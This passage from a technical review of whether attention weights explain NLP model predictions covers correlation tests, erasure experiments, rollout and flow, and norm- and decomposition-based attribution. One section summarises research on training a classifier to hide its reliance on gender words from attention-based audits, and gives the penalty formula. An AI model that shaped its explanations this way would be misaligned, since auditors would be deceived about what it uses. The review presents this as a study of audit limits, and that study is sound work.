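| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
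| Diabetes notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI puzzles, three tasks | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In the BiLSTM, attention correlated only modestly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is close to random, which could lower the correlations. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on every dataset except SNLI that correlation was higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out.

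They then kept the trained models' hidden states fixed and shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. For many texts, the typical change in the output was small, even when one word had received much of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. In a negative movie review, the original attention fell heavily on "waste". The search moved it to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is firmly negative.

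The exception was diabetes notes, where changing the attention weights considerably changed the model's positive predictions, probably because a few words in the note are enough to indicate the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights by itself.

### Erasing the most attended state

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention ranks the importance of the hidden states it averages. They did not examine how those states relate to words. Their main models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes and had a final attention layer over sentences. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and recomputed the output.

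Erasing the sentence with the most attention changed the predicted class in only 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. In just 1% to 3% of documents, erasing a random other sentence changed the class when erasing the top one did not. The sentences with the most attention were therefore more influential than average, but usually not necessary for the prediction. One likely reason is that several sentences may each be enough to identify the class, as when a question about sports reveals its topic more than once.

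Serrano and Smith allowed for this by erasing states in ranked order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking states by the gradient of the decision with respect to their attention weights usually worked better than ranking them by the weights. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did.

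The results depended heavily on the encoder. In models with attention directly over word embeddings, the predicted class changed after far fewer erasures, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Models whose encoders mixed only neighbouring words fell in between.

### Another explanation does not refute the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the inference from alternative weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces their weighted average to a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same output. Their existence doesn't change which weights the model used. Jain and Wallace had also detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model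 would produce those alternatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

1. Fix the attention weights to be uniform. If performance hardly drops, the task does not need learned attention and is a poor place to test it.
2. Retrain the model from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway.
3. Hand the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and see whether they help.
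4. Train a complete adversary, a model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible.

They measured performance by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score with a maximum of 1. With uniform weights, F1 dropped only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset with the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM results. They excluded both datasets and continued with four others.

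| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
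| Word-by-word network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Across retraining runs, attention stayed similar on SST but varied a lot on notes from patients without diabetes. This variation makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less remarkable.

The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, one adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. A working classifier can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this is harder to achieve than the search on individual texts had suggested.

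Their best evidence in favour of attention comes from the third test. On all four datasets, the word-by-word network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights made it much worse on SST and IMDB. The gap on the diabetes notes is less informative, because the adversary's own score had dropped to 0.690 with the same setting.

This shows that ordinary attention tends to select words that are useful for the task, but not that the weights describe how the LSTM reached its answer. An LSTM can attend to an uninformative word whose hidden state contains information from more useful words. A network that receives only the word itself cannot benefit from that weight, even if the weight accurately reflects how much the LSTM used that hidden state.

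### A weight on a state is not a weight on a word

Bahdanau and colleagues had already noted that each of their vectors contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby. If the attention weights stay fixed, the sensitivity of the average $c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ to word $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}$$

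With an averaging encoder, only the term $i = j$ remains, so a word's own attention weight scales its influence. In a BiLSTM, every term can contribute. The weight $\alpha_j$ then describes only the direct read of the state at position $j$, while word $j$ also reaches the output through the states at other positions.

This fits both the higher correlations with the averaging encoder and Serrano and Smith's results without an encoder. They also mention translation systems whose attention fell one word away from the expected source word because the recurrent encoder had shifted the information to a neighbouring word.

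Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar an LSTM's hidden states are to one another. They used conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all states, which is 1 when all states point in the same direction. LSTM states scored between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions. Attention averages the hidden states using weights that add up to 1, so if the states were identical, the average would be the same whatever the weights. When the states are similar, shuffling the weights produces similar averages, and so similar predictions.

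They tried two ways of making the states more distinct. One subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. The other, diversity training, adds conicity to the training loss. Diversity training reduced conicity by 71% to 93%, while accuracy changed by −7.7% to +6.7% relative to the ordinary LSTM.

Attention then passed the tests more often. Shuffling the weights changed the output more, and erasing states in order of attention changed the decision sooner. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate network to select a short set of words from which each model could still make its prediction. On the tweets, the share of attention on those words rose from 28% to 76%. On Yelp reviews, the share on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

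Similar states were thus one cause of the earlier failures. But the improved attention explains the modified model, not the original one, and states can be distinct without being specific to their own words. The results also varied by task, and on SNLI the agreement between attention and gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

Mohankumar and colleagues also argue that Kendall's $\tau$ is misleading because it counts the order of the many barely attended words as well as the few important ones. They used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the large values. For ordinary LSTMs, the correlation was 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.80 on IMDB, where Jain and Wallace had reported $\tau$ values of about 0.1 and 0.37 for similar models. On the second bAbI task, it was only 0.16. The choice of statistic therefore explains part of the original disagreement, but not all of it.

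Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each hidden state contains about the model's output (their mutual information). In BiLSTMs with the type of attention that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, states with higher attention weights tended to be more informative, though small differences in weight meant little. This is compatible with Serrano and Smith's results, since an informative state is dispensable if other states contain the same information.

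### Training a model to hide what it uses

Some researchers had used attention to audit classifiers, for instance by checking how much weight an occupation classifier gave to words such as "she". Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could defeat such an audit. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training objective:

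$$R = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{i \in \text{forbidden}} \alpha_i\right)$$

The penalty is about $4.6\,\lambda$ when forbidden words receive 99% of the attention and about $0.01\,\lambda$ when they receive 1%. It discourages the model from attending to these words but not from using them.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a BiLSTM to distinguish surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data arranged so that gender was a useful clue. A penalty on attention to gender words reduced that attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A BiLSTM trained without those words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was still using them. Three graduate students, however, judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the penalised model's.

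In another task, the pronouns in a biography completely determined the correct label. After training with the penalty, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had copied the information into neighbouring states. The accuracy of a model with attention directly over word embeddings fell to about 50%. Before its weights were set to zero, that model had given the pronouns much larger vectors to compensate for their tiny attention weights.

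The method did not always work. When the forbidden words made up an entire movie review and only an unrelated sentence remained, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT, a transformer, stayed at about 90%, even though the largest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2% to below 0.01%. The experiments show that an auditor cannot rely on attention without knowing how the developer trained the model. They do not show that attention is equally misleading in ordinary models, because the training here rewarded misleading attention.

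### The case for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers wanted to use attention as an explanation at all. Saliency methods such as gradient times input, relevance propagation and removal are designed to show a developer which input words mattered. Most of them follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in it, after the words may already have mixed. Gradients also take little compute. Researchers had already used gradients to judge attention, which raises the question of why they would not use the gradients directly.

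Bastings and Filippova's argument requires only that saliency methods be better suited than attention weights to showing which inputs influenced an output. They do not treat saliency as ground truth, and they acknowledge the known limits of removing words and of giving each word a single score. Attention weights still show exactly how heavily a given head weighted each position, and Bastings and Filippova consider it worthwhile to study what attention heads do.

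### Moving attention in decoder language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers with a single attention layer. In a transformer, each layer reads vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so attention weights in later layers correspond less directly to the original words. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation relay context forwards in small text-generating transformers. If they do, increasing attention to these function tokens might help the model use earlier text.

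Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the function tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, average attention at function-token positions rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Both percentages are relative to the original attention at those positions. They checked the increase only for tokens five positions back, so its size at longer distances is unknown.

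Behaviour did not improve as the relay idea predicts. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gains. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B worsened by up to 5 points. Both LLaMA results are based on only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is largely descriptive and does not drive the model's behaviour. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that giving function tokens more attention than the model learned to give them does not help. The learned weights could still matter, and the extra attention may have gone to tokens that held no further useful information.

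Their second argument is that how fast attention falls with distance does not predict how well models retrieve facts. The results do not support this. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. Average attention had fallen from its level at 5 tokens by 81.7%, 89.7% and 91.8% respectively, so the model that kept the most attention also retrieved best. A comparison of three models that differ in many other ways cannot establish a causal link, but these results are not evidence against one.

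*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of attention failing to match effects on behaviour. It compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less attention. The comparison covered 36 matched cases and averaged over the heads of one layer, so it provides little evidence about individual heads.

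### Which claims survived

The claim that attention ranks words by importance holds best for models in which attention is applied directly to each word's own vector, provided that training did not reward hiding the important words. It does not hold reliably for BiLSTM classifiers, where ranking hidden states by attention is better than ranking them at random but usually worse than ranking them by gradients. Wiegreffe and Pinter's more modest claim, that learned attention contains information about which words are useful, held on all four datasets where they tested it.

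Learned attention matters more in translation. In Pruthi and colleagues' English-to-German system, uniform weights lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 18.5, and *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also found that translation gets substantially worse without learned attention. Even so, the weights need not match the word alignment. In the English-to-German system, a mild penalty reduced attention on the aligned source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while BLEU fell only to 23.7.

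The 2026 experiments give little support for treating average attention as a measure of importance in decoder language models. They leave open whether particular heads, or attention combined across layers, would measure it better.

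## Attention rollout and attention flow: adding up paths across layers, from 2020

A transformer with twelve layers produces twelve sets of attention weights, and only the first set refers directly to the input tokens. A weight of 0.8 on "cabinets" in layer 10 shows that a head read the vector at that position, but not which words contributed to that vector. Explaining an output with upper-layer weights therefore requires knowing how much the lower layers have mixed the tokens.

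### How much of a token stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base, a 12-layer encoder, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. An encoder has no causal mask, so each position can read the tokens on both sides of it.

They first tested whether a hidden vector still reveals which token it started as. They trained a linear map to recover the original embeddings from hidden vectors, then checked whether the closest embedding in the same text belonged to the right token. In the last layer, it did for 93% of tokens.

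They then estimated how much each input token $x_i$ contributes to the hidden vector $e_j$ at position $j$, using the size of the gradient as a share of the total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own in 30% of cases.

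These results are compatible because the linear map only had to pick one token out of about 58, which it can do even if most of the vector comes from elsewhere. A share of 10.7% is about six times what each token would have if all contributed equally. So the vector at "cabinets" usually still identifies "cabinets", but a head that attends to it also receives a lot of other content. The shares measure sensitivity, so they have the weaknesses of gradients described earlier.

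### Attention weights with no effect

Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights in a single head can produce exactly the same output. For example, if one token's content lies exactly halfway between the contents of two others, moving 0.2 of the attention from the middle token to the other two, 0.1 each, leaves the head's output unchanged.

Such trade-offs must exist in long texts. A value vector in BERT-base has 64 numbers, so at most 64 tokens can have linearly independent value vectors. With 66 or more tokens, there is always a way to shift the weights without changing the output or their sum. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough shift keeps them positive. With 128 tokens, there are at least 63 independent ways to do this.

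In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that the proof starts from weights that are already computed. A real head must compute its weights from queries and keys, whose limited size rules out some alternative weights. They conclude that the weights are closer to unique than the proof implies, though still not unique.

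Based on the proof, Brunner and colleagues subtract the component of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared it with ordinary attention on five language tasks. Effective attention generally put less weight on punctuation and the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, but not on the classification token, whose final vector BERT uses to make its prediction. Some of the attention on separators was therefore irrelevant to what the heads computed. However, effective attention weights can be negative, so they are no longer proportions.

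### Rollout multiplies the layers

Abnar and Zuidema developed two methods for tracing upper-layer attention back to the input tokens. Both average the attention weights over all heads in a layer and add the residual connection as before, which gives a matrix $A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I$ for each layer $\ell$. Abnar and Zuidema treat the entries as proportions in attention rollout and multiply the matrices from the last layer $L$ down to the first:

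$$\tilde{A} = A_L\, A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of position $t$'s final vector that comes from input token $s$. Matrix multiplication multiplies the weights along each path from $s$ to $t$ and adds up the results, so rollout is an all-path score. Each row sums to 1. In the three-token example, the entries in C's row are 0.241 for A, 0.261 for B and 0.499 for C itself.

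### Flow treats weights as capacities

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each entry of $A_\ell$ as the capacity of an edge. A token's score is the maximum flow from that token to the output position, where no edge carries more than its capacity and everything that enters an intermediate node also leaves it. Standard maximum flow algorithms can compute this score.

In the three-token example, A can send content to C along three paths. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe:

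| Path from A to C | Capacities | Rollout (product) | Flow (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays in place, then C reads A | 1 and 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B reads A, then C reads B | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.45 |
| C reads A, then C keeps it | 0.025 and 0.525 | 0.0131 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.241 | 0.500 |

The same calculation gives B a flow of 0.475 and C a flow of 0.525. Flow therefore ranks A above B, whereas rollout ranks A slightly below B. The rankings differ because rollout multiplies the two weights of 0.45 on the path through B, giving about 0.2, while flow lets the full 0.45 through. The gap can be much larger in a deeper network, since a path with ten weights of 0.5 has a product of about 0.001 and a minimum of 0.5.

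The three flow scores add up to 1.5 because each token gets a separate calculation in which it may use all the pipes, so the scores are upper limits rather than shares. A token's flow is never below its rollout score, because the amount rollout sends through each pipe never exceeds that pipe's capacity. Flow also counts all paths, but when several paths use the same pipe, it cannot simply add up the smallest capacity on each path.

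Flow takes much more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) timed both on question-answering prompts of up to about 300 tokens. Rollout took 0.1 milliseconds per prompt, and flow took about 73 seconds with their solver. *FlowPrune* reduces the computation by removing unimportant edges and layers from the graph before computing flow, and in tests on LLaMA its results agreed closely with the full calculation.

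### Tests on verb number and sentiment

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in the example of the key and the cabinets. It was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced each token in turn with the symbol for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They ranked the tokens by this change and compared the ranking with those from attention, using Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's $\tau$. All scores are for the position whose final vector feeds the classifier.

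| Correlation with blanking, by layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with the effect of blanking far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer scores 0.69, almost as high as either method at its best. First-layer weights refer to actual tokens, so this high score fits the explanation that raw attention fails in higher layers because the vectors there mix information from several tokens. It also means that most of the two methods' advantage in this model disappears when raw attention is taken from the first layer.

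With input gradients instead of blanking, the last-layer correlation rose to 0.46 for raw attention but fell to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout, though with blanking the difference between them had disappeared by the last layers.

The advantage was much smaller on a larger pretrained model. The test used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. In the last layer, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The test used only 100 sentences and did not include blanking. These low correlations provide almost no evidence that the success on verb number carries over, but they do not prove that the attention scores are wrong, since gradients can miss important inputs.

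### What both methods assume

Rollout nevertheless became popular, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. It needs only the attention weights, at the price of several assumptions that it shares with flow:

- All heads matter equally. If one head out of eight gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others ignore it, the average is only 0.11, even if the output depends on that one head.
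- The residual connection always makes up half of a layer, a choice on which the shares in the three-token example depended heavily.
- Every token supplies an equally large value vector, so the weight alone determines how much content moves.
- The multilayer perceptrons change nothing, although in a real model they can amplify or erase what a position holds.
- No contribution is negative. A token that pushes the model away from its answer gets a positive score, and two paths with opposite effects add up when they should cancel.

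Both methods also compute their scores without using the model's predictions. At a given position, a token gets the same score whether a researcher wants to explain why the model favoured "is" or why it gave some probability to "are".

These simplifications can produce maps that contain little information about the particular text. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for two texts in six language models, three encoders and three text generators. The scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences looked very similar.

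Abnar and Zuidema's encoder had no causal mask, but they also expected that in models with one, rollout and flow would favour tokens near the beginning of a text unless corrected for how many positions each token can reach. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, extended flow to text generators with such a correction, designed to give every token the same score when all attention weights are equal. Jin and colleagues found that without a correction, rollout and flow scores in Qwen3 and Llama models mostly track a token's position.

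### Shared capacity and Generalized Attention Flow

Flow attracted further work because it seemed to offer a mathematical guarantee. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that flow scores for tokens in the same layer are Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is one member's share of a group's payoff, calculated by averaging what that member adds over every order in which the members could join. This guarantees, for example, that two members who always add the same amount receive equal shares. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute one maximum flow for the whole graph and score each token by the flow leaving it. Their proof assumes that blocking one token does not change how much flow the others in its layer can send.

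Metzger and colleagues showed with a small network that this assumption is false. In the network, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. The total flow is 0.5 whether one token contributes or both do, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25. A maximum flow can take 0.25 from each token, but it can also take the full 0.5 from one and nothing from the other.

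Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that this ambiguity is common. They built each graph in two equivalent ways, with the edges running forwards or backwards. Both versions had the same total flow, but the split between tokens differed for every sentence they tried. The original method avoids this because it calculates each token's maximum flow separately, and that maximum is unique even when several routes achieve it.

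To make the joint solution unique, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty to the optimisation, where $f_e$ is the flow through edge $e$, $c_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number:

$$-\mu \sum_e \left[\log f_e + \log(c_e - f_e)\right]$$

The penalty grows without limit as any edge approaches zero flow or full capacity, so there is exactly one best solution. In the small network above, it gives both tokens equal scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the scores are Shapley values, but they define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows in this one solution. Any scores are Shapley values if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, so the proof is not evidence of faithfulness. Metzger and colleagues describe the equivalent result for their own method as trivial.

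Generalized Attention Flow's more useful change is to the capacities. It can multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. Heads that affect the prediction then contribute more to the capacities, and the resulting scores depend on which output is being explained. The scores still leave out negative contributions.

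Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested this on BERT classifiers for five datasets. They masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger drop is better.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow, attention only | Flow, attention × gradient | Best method without flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
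| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, so its advantage on verb number did not carry over to these classifiers. Flow with gradients did best on four, but on Amazon and AG News it led the best alternative by only 0.005. Both flow columns use the same penalty, so the gradients account for the improvement between them. The flow calculation also seems to help, since a method that uses attention gradients without computing a flow scored lower than flow with gradients on all five datasets, though only by 0.006 on Yelp.

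## What an attended token contributes: value norms, decomposition and relevance, from 2020

Rollout and flow assume that every attended token supplies an equally large value vector. Removing that assumption takes only a rearrangement of the formula for a head's output. The output matrix $W_O$ is linear, so one can apply it to each value vector before adding them up:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, f(x_i), \qquad f(x_i) = W_O\, v_i$$

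The output is now a sum with one vector per token. How much a token adds depends on its attention weight and on the length, or norm, of its transformed value $f(x_i)$. Suppose a head reads three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_i)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "key" | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| "the" | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

The token "key" adds a vector 7.5 times as long as the separator's, with less than a fifth of the weight. A heat map of the weights would show a head that attends almost only to the separator.

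### Heavy attention that carries little

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these products in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier analyses had found that BERT attends heavily to separators, the classification token and punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the heavy weights but found that the products for these tokens were generally small. The higher a separator's attention weight, the shorter its transformed value vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

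This supports an idea that Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful. It can put its weight on a separator, whose short vector leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

Word frequency showed a similar pattern. Rarer words had longer transformed value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but frequency had almost no relation to the attention weights (0.06). Common words therefore had less influence in BERT mainly because their vectors were shorter, which a map of attention weights doesn't show.

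Norms also improved word alignment in a German-to-English translation system. For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues picked the German word with the highest score and compared these pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norms, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two dedicated alignment programs. These figures are for English words that the system had just received as input. For the word it was about to produce, the error rates were much higher, at 47.7% with attention weights and 41.4% with norms. Agreement with human alignments tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

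### Adding the residual connection and normalization

So far the sum leaves out the residual connection and layer normalization, a step in which BERT subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the sum to both in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. The standard deviation depends on all tokens together, but it is a known number once the model has run, so dividing each token's vector by it splits the output exactly.

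They then calculated how much of each position's new vector comes from other positions. They divided the norm of the other positions' combined contribution by the sum of that norm and the norm of the position's own contribution. In BERT-base, the average share was 97.1% when computed from attention weights alone and 85.2% when computed from norms within attention. It fell to 22.3% when they included the residual connection, and to 18.8% when they included normalization as well. Rollout's half-and-half rule gives 48.6%, so it greatly overstates how much a single layer of BERT mixes information between positions.

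*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) points out that the residual connection carries the output of earlier layers, which have already mixed in context. The low figure therefore does not mean that a vector in a late layer still consists mostly of its own token.

### Scoring nearness instead of length

A vector's length does not capture its direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors $(4, 0)$, $(-4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which sum to $(0, 2)$. Measured by length, the first two tokens each matter twice as much as the third, although their vectors cancel out.

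Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore score each contribution by how near it lies to the output. Their method is called ALTI, short for aggregation of layer-wise token-to-token interactions. If $T_j$ is token $j$'s contribution after the residual connection and normalization, and $y$ is the output vector, the score is

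$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k \rVert_1)}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ordinary length squares each entry first, so a few unusually large dimensions can dominate it, and transformers are known to have such dimensions. In the example, $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is 2. The third contribution is at distance 0 from $y$ and receives all the credit, while the first two are at distance 6 and receive none. ALTI then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

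Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on short movie reviews, the drop was 0.317 with ALTI and 0.074 with rollout. It was 0.223 with the best gradient method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. ALTI also produced the largest drops on longer reviews and on verb agreement. Most of the gain over norms came from using nearness instead. When rollout was used to combine the scores in each case, the drop on short reviews was 0.134 with norms and 0.300 with nearness measured by ordinary length. Switching to absolute values added only 0.017.

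Nearness can also miss a token's influence. In the example, the first token scores zero, but deleting its vector causes a large change in the sum, from $(0, 2)$ to $(-4, 2)$. ALTI measures contributions to the final vector and leaves out the classifier, so, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show which class a token supports.

### Carrying whole vectors through the network

Any method that ends in rollout reduces each contribution to a single number before the next layer, which loses information the next layer may depend on. In the rollout example with tokens A, B and C, B's vector contained content from both A and B. A head that reads B might copy only the part that came from A, such as whether a noun is singular, but rollout assumes it copies both in proportion.

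Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. At every layer, they write each position's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and push every part through the layer separately:

1. Attention multiplies each part by the value and output matrices and by the attention weights from the original run.
2. The residual connection adds the corresponding old part, and normalization divides by the known standard deviation.
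3. In the multilayer perceptron, each unit's activation function is replaced by a straight line through zero and the point that the unit actually reached. Multiplying every part by the slope of this line makes the parts add up to the true output.
4. At the end, the parts pass through the classifier in the same way. Each token receives a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to the model's output for it.

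Bias terms don't belong to any token, so the method divides them among the parts according to size and alignment. The resulting score covers all paths and lets opposing contributions cancel.

The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability when Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens. GlobEnc, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, combines norms with rollout.

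| Method | Movie reviews (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Question answering (QNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Removing the classifier from DecompX hurt its results more than removing the perceptrons or the biases. Part of its lead over ALTI therefore comes from having information about which class to explain. Keeping vectors also helps, since even a version without perceptrons and biases beat GlobEnc. These results cover only BERT-sized encoders, because Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test large language models.

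The straight-line step is a rule for assigning credit, and it can misjudge the effect of removing a token. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If token A supplies 3 and token B supplies −4, the output is zero and both tokens receive zero credit, but without B the unit would output 3.

### Zeroing one value vector

Mohebbi and colleagues replaced such rules with a small experiment inside each layer, called value zeroing. To measure how much position $i$ takes from token $j$, they set $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, recompute the layer's output at $i$, and take the cosine distance between the new and old outputs. The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same, and the recomputed output includes the perceptron without approximation. In the example of cancelling vectors, value zeroing would show a large change for the first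 token, which ALTI scores as zero.

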